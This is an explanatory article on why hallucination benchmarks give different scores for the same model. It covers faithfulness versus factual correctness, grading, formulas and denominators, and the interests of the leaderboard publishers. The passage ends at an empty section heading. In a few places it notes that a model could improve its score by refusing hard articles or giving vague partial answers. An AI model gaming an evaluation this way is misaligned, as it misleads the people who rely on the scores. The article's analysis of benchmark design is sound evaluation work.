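# Why hallucination benchmarks give different scores for the same model

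## What hallucination benchmarks measure and why their scores conflict

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. Some of what it writes is false or has no basis in the document it should be working from, which researchers call hallucination. These errors usually read as smoothly as the rest of the text. A hallucination benchmark is a standard test of how often a model hallucinates. The testers give every model the same tasks, mark the results in the same way and publish a score, usually on a ranked list called a leaderboard.

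Scores for the same model can be very far apart and still all be right, as with the two models below. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported a hallucination rate of 4.2%. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, tracked that figure through archived copies of the announcement. Six days after the release, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) put the rate at 51%. For Google's older Gemini 3 Pro, Vectara, a company that sells hallucination detection, found hallucinations in 13.6% of the model's summaries. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the model correctly answered 72.1% of the questions in a test called SimpleQA Verified, leaving more than a quarter without a correct answer.

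### Two faults under one name

The word "hallucination" is often used for two separate faults. Hugging Face's *The Hallucinations Leaderboard*, which introduced an early public ranking of open models, describes hallucination as content that may not agree with real-world facts or with the user's input. *FaithBench* (2024), a paper on errors in machine-written summaries, calls text "non-factual" when world knowledge does not support it and "unfaithful" when it departs from the input, and then deals only with unfaithful text. The paper behind the Hugging Face ranking, also titled *The Hallucinations Leaderboard* (2024), likewise sorts its tests into a factuality group and a faithfulness group.

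An output is faithful if the text the model received supports everything the output says. It is factually correct if what it says is true, regardless of that text. Neither property guarantees the other. For example, if a company's annual report misstates its revenue, a summary that repeats the figure is faithful but factually wrong.

The two properties also depend on different sources of information. To test faithfulness, the tester gives the model a document and instructs it to use only what the document says. Many tests of factual correctness supply only a question, so the model has to rely on information stored during training in its parameters, the billions of numbers that make up the model. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. A model can have a lot of it and still misstate what a document says. On the leaderboard that Vectara launched in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one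 of Google's small and cheap models, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and strongest model, was not in the top 25.

### The parts of a benchmark

Any published score depends on the test items, the prompt, the model configuration, the grader, the formula and the leaderboard where it appears. Following one summary and one short question through all six will show how much each can matter.

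Vectara tests models by having them summarise articles. Its set holds more than 7,700 articles on subjects from sport to law, about half of them simple and half complex, and some are as long as 32,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The set is not public, but Vectara has published a passage from one of the simple articles. The writer describes living with panic disorder, says that two to three per cent of Americans have it, compared with 18.1 per cent for anxiety disorders in general, and quotes Carolyn Rodriguez, a psychiatrist at Stanford.

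The short question comes from a different kind of set, SimpleQA Verified, which has 1,000 questions. According to *SimpleQA Verified*, a description by the outside research organisation Epoch AI, 22% of them ask for a date, 20% for a person and 19% for a number. Human workers supplied the original questions, and the selection favoured those that were difficult for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The score therefore doesn't estimate how often a model errs on the questions people ordinarily ask it. A made-up example in the same style, though probably too easy for the real set, is "In what year did the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State open?"

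Such a question needs a reference answer, the answer that the benchmark's authors recorded as correct. Here it might be 1940. The trouble is that the 1940 bridge collapsed after four months and its replacement opened in 1950, so a model that answers "1950" has a fair case and would still lose the point. Real question sets have had faults of this sort. Google DeepMind's *Evals* lists noisy and incorrect labels among the problems that its researchers set out to correct in the original SimpleQA, which came from OpenAI. (The summary needs no reference answer. The article itself does that job.)

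The next part is the prompt, the instructions sent to the model with the item. Vectara tells the model to use only the information in the passage and not its own knowledge, to draw no inferences, and to keep the summary under a fifth of the original length. If the model cannot do the task, it must reply with a fixed sentence saying so. Suppose the model's summary places Dr Rodriguez at "Stanford University in California". That is true but does not appear in the printed passage, so it is a fault under Vectara's rules but would pass a test of factual correctness. A summary saying that 18.1 per cent of Americans have panic disorder would fail both. The bridge question needs less instruction, although telling the model that it may say "I don't know" could well change its answer.

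Benchmarks test a particular configuration of a model, so the name "GPT-6 Astra" does not fully identify what was tested. A configuration is the exact build together with its reasoning effort (how much computation it may use before it answers), its tools, its prompt and any fallback model that answers when the main one declines. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page lists five effort levels, from low to max, and the 51% was measured at max. The default is medium, so the 51% may not hold for someone who uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface without changing the setting. Forlini noted that OpenAI's announcement carried a disclaimer that each score was the maximum at any effort. Tools matter even more for the bridge question, because a model with web search can look up the year, and then the test no longer isolates parametric knowledge.

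The grader is the person or model that labels each output. Vectara uses its own detection model, HHEM, which compares the summary with the article and returns a score between 0 and 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The label applies to the whole summary, so one bad clause among six good sentences can make it count as a hallucination, and a summary with four bad clauses counts no more than a summary with one. Whether the phrase "in California" would lower the score below 0.5 depends on HHEM as much as on the model that wrote it.

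For the bridge question, the grader, usually another language model, compares the response with the reference answer and labels it correct, wrong or an abstention. An abstention is a refusal to answer or a statement such as "I don't know." Artificial Analysis adds a label for partial answers.

Once responses are labelled, benchmarks calculate their scores differently. Vectara reports the share of summaries that HHEM flags, counting only articles that the model summarised. It also reports an "answer rate", because a model could otherwise improve its score by refusing hard articles. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. Accuracy on SimpleQA Verified is the share of all questions answered correctly, so abstaining on the bridge question lowers a model's accuracy but does not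 count as a hallucination. Gemini 3 Pro's 72.1% accuracy therefore does not imply a 27.9% hallucination rate, since some unknown part of the remainder may be abstentions.

Finally, publishers choose which scores to show and may change them later. Vectara's chart of the 25 best models leaves out any with an answer rate below 95%. OpenAI changed its figure for Astra from 4.2% to 2% by the late afternoon of launch day, but it was 4.2% again when Forlini wrote on 4 September. The rate for the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4% and also returned to its original value. An OpenAI spokesperson gave Forlini a general explanation, saying that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint (a saved version of the model), the scaffold (the software around it) and the run, and that the company had made fixes so that the numbers gave its best estimate.

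That is plausible but incomplete. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, also told Forlini that the checkpoint, configuration, surrounding software and grading set-up are typically all still changing in the last days before a launch. But he wanted companies to say what had changed whenever they revise a score. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, pointed out that OpenAI's system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, gives hardly any detail about the hallucination test and omits even the number of test items. The difference between 2% and 4.2% could come from a changed grader or from a handful of answers, and readers cannot tell which.

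### Who runs the boards

OpenAI has an obvious interest in a low hallucination figure for its own model, and the organisations behind the better-known public leaderboards have different interests of their own.

Vectara has tracked hallucination rates since 2023, according to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, a paper on its own work. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching documents and having the model answer from them.) The company sells HHEM, the grader on its leaderboard, along with a product that corrects hallucinations, and its announcement of the new leaderboard ends by offering both. Poor scores for well-known models therefore help Vectara advertise its detector. The numbers are still worth considering because Vectara publishes its prompt, cut-off and formula, and the paper acknowledges the limitations of current detection methods and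 proposes a different grader. But outsiders cannot inspect the full set of articles, and Vectara sells the grader behind its own ranking, so readers must take these two of the six parts largely on trust.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models on ability, price and speed, publishes AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Four of its staff, Declan Jackson, William Keating, George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, wrote the paper that introduced the test. In October 2026 the firm released version 1.1, which drops saturated questions, those that nearly all current models answer correctly. Most models now score lower on the overall measure, and Artificial Analysis says on the leaderboard that the dataset changed and the models did not get worse. Removing saturated questions is sound practice, and it also benefits the firm, which has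 no language model of its own to promote but needs people to return to its leaderboard. They would have little reason to return if every model scored alike.

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research created SimpleQA Verified, and its leaderboard is on Kaggle, a data-science site that Google owns. Google therefore maintains a test on which its own Gemini models compete. The 72.1% score for Gemini 3 Pro, up from 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, appeared in a Google DeepMind announcement that also ranked Gemini 3 Pro first on FACTS, the company's own suite of factuality tests. The best safeguard against bias toward Google's models is that Google has released the questions and evaluation code, so anyone with access to a model can repeat the test. However, published questions and answers can end up in the text used to train later models.

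### The order of the checks

When two leaderboards give the same model different scores, the first thing to compare is the property each one tests, because this takes the least effort to check and can explain the widest gap. If one measures faithfulness to a supplied text and the other measures factual correctness, the scores don't conflict, and there is often no need to look further. The next thing to compare is the formula, because two leaderboards can test the same property but use different denominators. A sentence or two in each leaderboard's definitions is normally enough to check this.

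The next thing to compare is the dataset, including its version. When Vectara moved from 1,000 articles to more than 7,700 longer and harder ones, hallucination rates rose well above those on the old leaderboard, as the company had expected. The grader is harder to check because that requires some idea of how often it is wrong. The date and model configuration come next. Leaderboards record these details inconsistently, and they go out of date quickly. OpenAI, for example, has already followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra.

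The last factor is chance, since any score from a limited number of items would differ slightly on another run. OpenAI estimates this variation at a few percentage points, which could explain the gap between 2% and 4.2%, but not the gap between 4.2% and 51%.

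## Identifying the property tested: faithfulness to a source or correctness about the world

The name of a benchmark is a poor guide to the property it tests. Vectara's current leaderboard tests whether a summary is faithful to its source article, since the grader receives only those two texts and nobody checks either of them against the world. Yet Vectara's announcement presented the leaderboard as a way to compare the "factuality" of language models and described hallucination as generating factually incorrect information, so a reader would expect a test of factual correctness.

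A more reliable method is to take one statement and work out how the benchmark would mark it. There are four cases, because the source may or may not support the statement, and the statement may or may not be true. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document stating that the most recent Summer Olympics took place in Cape Town in 2024. The Games were in Paris, and Cape Town has never hosted them. Here are four statements that a model might make after reading that document.

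| Statement | Does the document support it? | Is it true? | Faithfulness test | Factual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There was a Summer Olympics in 2024. | Yes | Yes | Pass | Pass |
| The 2024 Games took place in Cape Town. | Yes | No | Pass | Fail |
| The 2024 Games took place in Paris. | No | Yes | Fail | Pass |
| The 2024 Games took place in Madrid. | No | No | Fail | Fail |

Suppose a user asks where, according to the document, the Games took place. "Cape Town" is faithful to the document but false. Bang and colleagues count the true answer, "Paris", as a hallucination because it is unfaithful to the document. A good human assistant would probably say that the document names Cape Town but the Games were in Paris. Vectara's instructions rule out that answer because they forbid the model to use its own knowledge or add an explanation. Other things being equal, a model that habitually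 corrects its sources will do worse on Vectara's leaderboard than one that copies their mistakes.

According to *FaithBench*, the passages used for Vectara's earlier leaderboard came from datasets for summarisation, fact-checking and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). Some passages mixed details about two unrelated people in the same profession to try to make the model confuse them.

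### The case for separating hallucination from factuality

Bang and colleagues propose defining hallucination as output that is inconsistent with something the model had access to. They call it intrinsic if the output is inconsistent with the text in the prompt, and extrinsic if it is inconsistent with the training data. They exclude agreement with the world from this definition and call it factuality.

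The Paris answer is their example of an intrinsic hallucination. In their extrinsic example, a user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, and the model replies that the shop is known for its unique collections of novels. This reply doesn't contradict the prompt, but the training data could not have supported it.

The third example from Bang and colleagues is the most contentious. A model whose training data ends in September 2023 tells a user that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo in 2021. That answer has been wrong since the Paris Games, but it agrees with everything the model has been given. Bang and colleagues call this a factuality problem, not a hallucination.

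Bang and colleagues have practical reasons for separating hallucination from factual errors. One is that the two faults need different remedies. Training a model to abstain when it is unsure will reduce hallucination but won't add to its knowledge, while giving it search results can fill gaps in its knowledge. A developer with a single score for both faults can't tell which remedy to try. Another reason is that testing factuality requires someone outside the model to decide what is true, which is difficult or controversial for some questions. They think the standard for hallucination is easier to set because it consists of text the model has already received.

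They also complain that researchers use benchmarks for hallucination and benchmarks for factual error interchangeably. Their main example is TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Many people treat it as a hallucination benchmark, although it measures factuality. Two widely cited surveys of the field add to the confusion by listing factual errors as a type of hallucination.

The argument about remedies is convincing, but the argument about standards is weaker, at least for anyone outside the company that trained the model. Developers rarely publish their training data, and the datasets are too large for anyone to read. The definition is also very permissive, since Bang and colleagues do not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. Large collections of web text support many false claims, so a model could repeat a conspiracy theory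 from a forum in its training data without being counted as hallucinating.

Bang and colleagues have to use substitutes for the training data. For one test, they generate short questions from Wikipedia, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. For another, they ask about things that do not exist, which no training data can cover. The Wikipedia test looks almost exactly like an ordinary factual test, but they choose questions whose answers were probably in the model's training data, so a wrong answer is harder to attribute to missing information.

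Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, reject this approach by name. They check answers against authoritative publications and say they are not looking for contradictions with the input or the training data. By *HalluLens*'s definitions, theirs is a factuality benchmark, but one of its main results is a "hallucination rate". The Tokyo answer would be marked differently on the two benchmarks. Jackson and colleagues accept that their test disadvantages models with older training data, and they consider it reasonable to reward recent knowledge. This has little effect on their own data, because fewer than 2% of their questions first became answerable in 2025.

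### Additions that a reader may welcome

People also disagree about what counts as faithful. Few readers would object to the words "in California" in the summary that placed Dr Rodriguez at "Stanford University in California", and some would find them useful.

In *FaithBench*, human annotators marked each suspect span in a summary and gave it one of three labels. A span is "benign" if it is clearly a hallucination but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so that a reader would accept or even welcome it. It is "questionable" if people could reasonably disagree about whether it is a hallucination. The remaining hallucinations are "unwanted". These are either intrinsic, meaning that the source passage contradicts them, or extrinsic, meaning that the passage neither supports nor implies them and they are not factual.

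Counting or ignoring benign cases can move a model several places in the ranking. In 21.3% of summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, the worst fault was benign. When only unwanted hallucinations counted, its rate was 49.2% and it ranked fourth of ten models. When all three categories counted, its rate was 83.6% and it tied for seventh. OpenAI's much older GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from second place to first. All these rates are far higher than Vectara's because *FaithBench* kept only difficult cases, on which automatic detectors had disagreed. Someone choosing between the two models would first need to decide whether a correct but unrequested detail is a fault.

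People apply the finer categories less consistently. *FaithBench* measures agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.68 when annotators only had to separate unwanted hallucinations from summaries that were consistent or benign, and 0.58 when "questionable" was a third option. Vectara's flat ban on outside knowledge is cruder but easier to state, and probably easier to apply.

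### Why the terms do not translate

*HalluLens* and *FaithBench* both use the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" but define them differently. *HalluLens* defines an extrinsic hallucination as one that conflicts with the training data. *FaithBench* defines it as a claim that is false and absent from the passage, whether or not it conflicts with the training data.

*FaithBench* would most likely call the detail "in California" benign. In *HalluLens*, it fits the definition of intrinsic hallucination, which covers statements that the input doesn't support as well as statements that it contradicts. That puts it in the same category as Paris in the Olympics example. It cannot be extrinsic, because any large training set will contain Stanford's location.

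If the summary gives Dr Rodriguez an invented age, *FaithBench* would call the error extrinsic. Under *HalluLens*, both labels fit. The error is intrinsic because the input does not support the age, and extrinsic because the input can neither support nor refute it and it presumably conflicts with the training data. *HalluLens* does not specify which label takes priority. It may not need to, because its own extrinsic tests give the model no document, but anyone who uses the terms for summaries will find errors that fit both.

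Even the Paris answer is hard to classify under *FaithBench*, because the label depends on the reader. The answer contradicts the document, which suggests an intrinsic, unwanted hallucination. But it is also true, and a reader who noticed the document's mistake might welcome the correction, which suggests a benign hallucination.

For these reasons, it is better not to translate one paper's terms into another's. A reader can classify nearly any benchmark by asking what the grader compares the output with and whether the model was given that text.

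### What each benchmark asks the model to do

In Vectara's test of faithfulness, how much a model could gain or lose by using its own knowledge depends on the article. When summarizing an article on panic attacks, a model could fill a gap from general knowledge and often be right, though it would still break the test's rules. General knowledge helps little with Vectara's example of a complex article, a passage from a media processor's technical manual. The passage explains how the state of certain pins at start-up determines the order in which the device tries its boot modes, and one wrong pin number would make the summary inaccurate. Vectara found higher hallucination rates on complex articles than on simple ones, and generally higher rates on longer articles.

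SimpleQA Verified gives the model a short question with no document or search tool, so it measures whether the model can answer correctly from what it learned in training rather than whether it is faithful to a source.

AA-Omniscience has the same design but more specialised questions. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, in fields that Jackson and colleagues chose for their economic importance. One requires the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is graded "partially correct", "28.0" is graded incorrect, and a reply that the model would need to check a table counts as not attempting the question.

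Unlike a plain quiz, the benchmark instructs the model to give only the answer, or to say that it does not know, because admitting this is better than being wrong. The results therefore reflect both knowing the fact and recognising when one doesn't know it. CodingFleet (2026), a software vendor that compares models on its blog, describes the benchmark's overall index as a measure of calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its knowledge. That fairly describes what the penalty for wrong answers adds, but a model also needs to know a good deal to score highly.

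Tests of correctness about the world count an answer as correct if it agrees with a reference answer, which also comes from a text. For AA-Omniscience, an automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 drew questions from authoritative publications, then revised or removed the weak ones. It removed a question about the date the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because that tests knowledge of a web page rather than of Python. It also rewrote "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020. These changes bring the test closer to measuring truth in general, but they don't correct errors in the publications. If a publication is wrong, a model that gives the true answer will lose the point.

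#### FACTS

Google DeepMind's FACTS suite tests several properties under one name. In the grounding part, the model answers from a document it is given, which tests faithfulness. In the parametric part, it answers factual questions without search. In the search part, it has web search and must find and combine information. In the multimodal part, it answers questions about images and must describe what is there without inventing details, which is close to faithfulness with the image as the source.

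Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives the scores of three models, as percentages.

| Part of FACTS | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | 69.0 | 69.6 | 62.1 |
| Parametric | 76.4 | 55.8 | 30.6 |
| Search | 83.8 | 77.7 | 73.2 |
| Multimodal | 46.1 | 44.1 | 39.2 |

Gemini 3 Pro's overall score of 68.8% is the simple average of its scores on four parts. It doesn't support Hacks/Hackers' conclusion that even the best model gets facts wrong about a third of the time. A quarter of the average comes from the grounding part, where a true statement can fail because the document doesn't contain it. Another quarter comes from the image part, which pulls the average down sharply. On questions with search, the model scored 83.8%. The score on the relevant part is a better guide than the overall score to how a model will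 do on a particular kind of work.

#### HalluHard

*HalluHard* (2026) is closer to how people use chatbots for research. Its questions cover legal cases, medical guidelines, academic research and programming, and each is followed by further questions in the same conversation. Models can be run with web search. The model has to cite sources for its factual claims, and the grader looks up the cited material and checks whether it supports them. This is a form of faithfulness, but unlike in Vectara's test, the model chooses its own sources. The model can fail by misreporting a good source or by citing a source that does not exist.

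### Citing real sources as a third property

Neither faithfulness nor factual correctness covers whether a model's citations are real and relevant. A model can state a true fact but attach a dead link to it, or cite a real article that has nothing to do with it. A test that checks only the claim will miss both errors.

Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools for *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025). They gave each tool excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary search engine could find the articles from the same excerpts, but the AI tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Of the 200 citations from xAI's Grok 3, 154 led to error pages.

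Those tools are a year and a half old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The study is still useful as an example of a separate test, because a tool could fail it by giving the wrong address even if the news articles were true and the tool could summarise them well.

Checking a citation properly means confirming that the link works, that it leads to the source the model named, and that the source supports the claim. The last check resembles Vectara's test. A "citation accuracy" score may cover any or all of these checks, so it needs the same scrutiny as a hallucination rate.

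### Whether the properties go together

If the most faithful models were also the most factually correct, the distinction would matter less because a reader could choose a model by either score. One way to check is to rank the same models on both properties and calculate Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

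Two tests of the same property can rank models in nearly the same order. *FaithBench* lists ten models with their ranks on Vectara's leaderboard at the time. When unwanted and questionable hallucinations are counted together, the rank correlation between the two lists is 0.96. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because *FaithBench* took its summaries from Vectara's leaderboard. But the two lists used different graders, humans for *FaithBench* and a detection model for Vectara.

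The comparison across properties uses eight models from Vectara's launch commentary. The commentary ranks Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite first, with DeepSeek V3.2 "not far behind", and names six well-known models with hallucination rates above 10%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the leaderboard for version 1 of that test, has results for all eight. The commentary also mentions Mistral Large and IBM's Granite 4 but gives no version or size, so the table leaves them out. Where Artificial Analysis lists several effort settings for a model, the table uses the highest. For DeepSeek R1, the table uses the May 2025 release.

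| Model | Vectara hallucination rate | AA-Omniscience v1 hallucination rate | AA-Omniscience v1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% | 75% | 18% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | "not far behind" | 82% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 10% | 47% | 32% |
| Grok 4 | Over 10% | 64% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | Over 10% | 82% | 41% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Over 10% | 84% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | 91% | 56% |
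| gpt-oss-120B | Over 10% | 91% | 22% |

Treating the last six models as tied on Vectara's board gives a rank correlation of 0.26 between the two hallucination rates. With each model's lowest effort setting, the correlation drops to −0.17. Neither figure is distinguishable from zero, because with only eight models a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 in either direction for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

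Accuracy gives a different result. Its correlation with faithfulness is −0.44 at the highest effort and −0.51 at the lowest, so the more faithful models tended to be less accurate. Flash-Lite, which leads Vectara's leaderboard, had the lowest accuracy in the table, and Gemini 3 Pro had the highest. This may be because more accurate models have more facts to add to a summary, and Vectara counts additions as faults.

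That conclusion would be premature, because eight models are too few and their selection biases the result. They come from Vectara's commentary, which focuses on surprises, so they will show more of a reversal than the whole leaderboard would. They do establish that a model can rank well on one leaderboard without ranking well on the other.

Extending the comparison to more models requires checking which model and configuration each score belongs to. A name such as "GPT-5" can refer to several configurations, whose hallucination rates on version 1 of AA-Omniscience range from 76% to 86%. Tables on other websites can also list one model's score under another model's name. CodingFleet's comparison, for example, lists GLM-5's score under GLM-5.1 and Qwen 3.5 Flash's score under Qwen 3.6 Flash. CodingFleet explains this in its notes, but anyone who copied only the numbers would attribute them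 to the wrong models.

FACTS avoids part of this problem because it tests both properties in one suite. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored almost the same on grounding, but GPT-5 was about 20 points behind on the parametric questions. Claude Opus 4.5 scored lowest of the three on both. The three models' scores span less than 8 points on grounding and almost 46 on parametric knowledge. This is a small sample, but it suggests that current models differ much more in factual recall than in faithfulness to a document.

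*Beware AI's Tall Tales*, a larger study from the University of Hong Kong's business school, tested 37 Chinese and American models in Chinese. It scored each model on its control of factual and of faithful hallucination, and ranked two versions of GPT-5 first and second overall. Most models did better on faithfulness, which fits the common-sense expectation that following a text is easier than recalling a fact. However, the difference between the two scores depends on how hard the questions in each half were, and it does not show whether the same models led in both halves.

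### Which property matters for which use

For summaries of documents, the relevant property is faithfulness. A solicitor who asks for a summary of a contract needs to know what the contract says, including any clause that rests on a mistake. If the model silently corrects the mistake, the solicitor will not find out about it. The relevant scores are therefore those from Vectara's leaderboard and the grounding part of FACTS, not the AA-Omniscience rate. The strict standard suits a contract better than a summary of a medical article for patients, where a short explanation of a technical term would be a benign addition and probably welcome. Bang and colleagues make a similar point about sources that contradict well-known facts, where the application determines whether the model should follow the source or the facts.

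When a model answers from memory, there is no source to be faithful to, so the relevant property is factual correctness, which SimpleQA Verified, AA-Omniscience and the parametric part of FACTS all measure. The choice of model also depends on the consequences of a wrong answer. Someone settling a bet may want the model that answers the most questions correctly, but a nurse checking a dose would be better served by one that abstains rather than give a wrong answer. Readers can identify such a model only from a benchmark that records abstentions separately.

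A model doing research with web search needs all of these properties at different moments. It first needs enough parametric knowledge to search well. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that does not understand an acronym may search for the wrong thing. The model then has to report the pages it finds faithfully and notice when one of them is wrong, which a purely faithful model would not do. Finally, it has to cite pages that exist and support its claims. The search part of FACTS and *HalluHard* come closest to testing this whole chain. Vectara's hallucination rate covers only how the model reads the pages, and AA-Omniscience's mostly reflects how the model behaves when it has no pages to read.

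## Reading the formula: what counts as an error and what it is divided by

Two benchmarks can test the same property, label every answer identically and still give very different hallucination rates, because there is no agreed formula. For a test of short questions, the calculation starts from four counts: correct answers (C), incorrect answers (I), partially correct answers (P) and abstentions (A). These add up to N, the total number of questions.

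Accuracy is nearly always the number of correct answers (C) divided by the total number of questions (N). A hallucination rate is usually the number of incorrect answers (I) divided by the number of all questions, only those the model attempted, or only those it failed to answer correctly.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about a research paper of the same name, gives enough data to calculate every version of the formula for two small, now outdated models on the original SimpleQA. o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The breakdown has no category for partial answers, so P is zero.

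| Measure | Formula | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C/N | 24% | 22% |
| Error rate | I/N | 75% | 26% |
| Error rate among attempts | I/(C + I + P) | 76% | 54% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | I/(I + P + A) | 99% | 33% |
| Net score | 100(C − I)/N | −51 | −4 |

The same answers could therefore give a hallucination rate of 75%, 76% or 99% for o4-mini, and 26%, 54% or 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. OpenAI uses the error rate, I/N. o4-mini is slightly more accurate, but every other row favours gpt-5-thinking-mini, by a margin that depends heavily on the formula.

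The error rate is useful for estimating how many wrong answers a batch of questions will produce. Once the model has answered a question, the error rate among attempts is a better guide to how likely that answer is to be wrong. The AA-Omniscience rate shows how often the model answered wrongly when it could have abstained.

A model that never abstains and never gives a partial answer therefore has an AA-Omniscience rate of 100%, whether it gets 10 questions in 100 right or 99, because all its non-correct responses are wrong.

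### Converting a rate into wrong answers

The simplest way to compare two published rates is to turn both into wrong answers per 100 questions. For AA-Omniscience, this means multiplying the hallucination rate by the percentage of questions the model did not answer correctly. Where the leaderboard shows a net score, subtracting it from accuracy gives the same result.

On version 1.1, Artificial Analysis gives Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an accuracy of 68%, the highest on the board, and a net score of 46. That makes about 22 wrong answers per 100 questions. Since the model failed to answer 32 questions correctly, its hallucination rate is about 69%. A reader who took that figure as the share of all answers that were wrong would overestimate the errors threefold. (GPT-6 Astra's 51% is a rate of the same kind.)

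Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, which is only possible if it answers roughly 59 of every 100 questions correctly and 5 incorrectly. That is about nine fewer right answers and seventeen fewer wrong ones than Fable 5.1.

Even without an accuracy figure, a hallucination rate limits how many wrong answers a model can have given. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the board, 4%, so it gave at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions. Its net score is no higher than that of third-placed Fable 5.1, which limits its accuracy to about 49% and puts its wrong answers between 2 and 4 per 100. Cohere's Command A+ has a rate of 14%, so it gave at most 14 wrong answers per 100. It could have that rate whether it answered half the questions correctly or hardly any.

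The rate can hide differences in knowledge almost completely. In their paper on the first version of the test, Jackson and colleagues reported that Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%, which means it gave about 22 wrong answers and 16 correct ones per 100 questions. On the same version, Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate nearly three times as high, at 72.6%, but it gave only about 24 wrong answers per 100 questions and got 67 right.

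Published articles also sometimes get the denominator wrong. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, on the site of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, describes the AA-Omniscience rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and an 88% rate. These cannot both be shares of all answers, because they add up to 142%. The correct denominator is the questions the model did not answer correctly, which is 46 out of every 100. 88% of 46 is about 40 wrong answers, and subtracting 40 from 54 gives 14, close to the article's net score of 13. In any table, if accuracy and the hallucination rate add up to more than 100%, they have different denominators.

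Even Artificial Analysis's own descriptions of its hallucination rate vary. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the model attempted 93.4% of the questions and got 67.2% right. It described the hallucination rate, 72.6%, as the share of non-correct questions on which the model "attempted to respond". Taken literally, that share would include partial answers and be 80%. The launch announcement by Jackson and colleagues defined the rate as incorrect answers divided by the sum of incorrect answers and abstentions, which excludes partial answers and would give 78%. The formula in their paper, I/(I + P + A), fits the published numbers, with partial answers making up a little over 2% of all responses. A model that gave vague replies more often could lower its rate considerably, because partial answers count in the denominator but not in the numerator.

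### How learning can raise the rate

Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstains on 25. Its AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is 25 out of 50, or 50%. After further training, it correctly answers 20 of the questions it used to decline. It now has 70 correct answers, the same 25 wrong ones and 5 abstentions, so its hallucination rate rises to 25 out of 30, or 83%.

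The second model gives users no more wrong answers than before. Its net score rises from 25 to 45, and its error rate among attempts falls from 33% to 26%. Its hallucination rate goes up only because the 20 questions are no longer in the denominator.

A model cannot lower its rate by answering a question it would otherwise have declined, because a correct answer makes the denominator smaller and a wrong answer makes the numerator larger. Learning does lower the rate when it replaces a wrong answer with a correct one, so its effect depends on whether the model previously guessed or abstained on the questions it now answers correctly.

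On the first version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis found that accuracy rose from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 67.2% for Fable 5.1, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. That nine-point increase corresponds to about two more wrong answers per 100 questions, from 22 to 24. The net score stayed at about 43 because the extra correct and extra wrong answers cancelled out. The hallucination rate is divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, so the higher accuracy alone would have raised it to 67% even if the number of wrong answers had stayed the same. About 3.5 of the nine points therefore come from the smaller denominator, and the rest come from additional errors.

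The hallucination rate also affects a more prominent ranking, Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which ranks models overall. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, AA-Omniscience accuracy has a weight of 10% in the Index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate has a weight of 5%. Suppose Fable 5.1 learned the answer to one more question in every hundred, where it had previously declined to answer. The accuracy component would add 0.10 points to the Index, but the hallucination rate would rise from 22 out of 32 to 22 out of 31, which would subtract about 0.11. The model's Index score would therefore fall slightly even though it knew more. Using the net score in the Index would avoid this, since a new correct answer always raises the net score.

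### Refusals in summarisation tests

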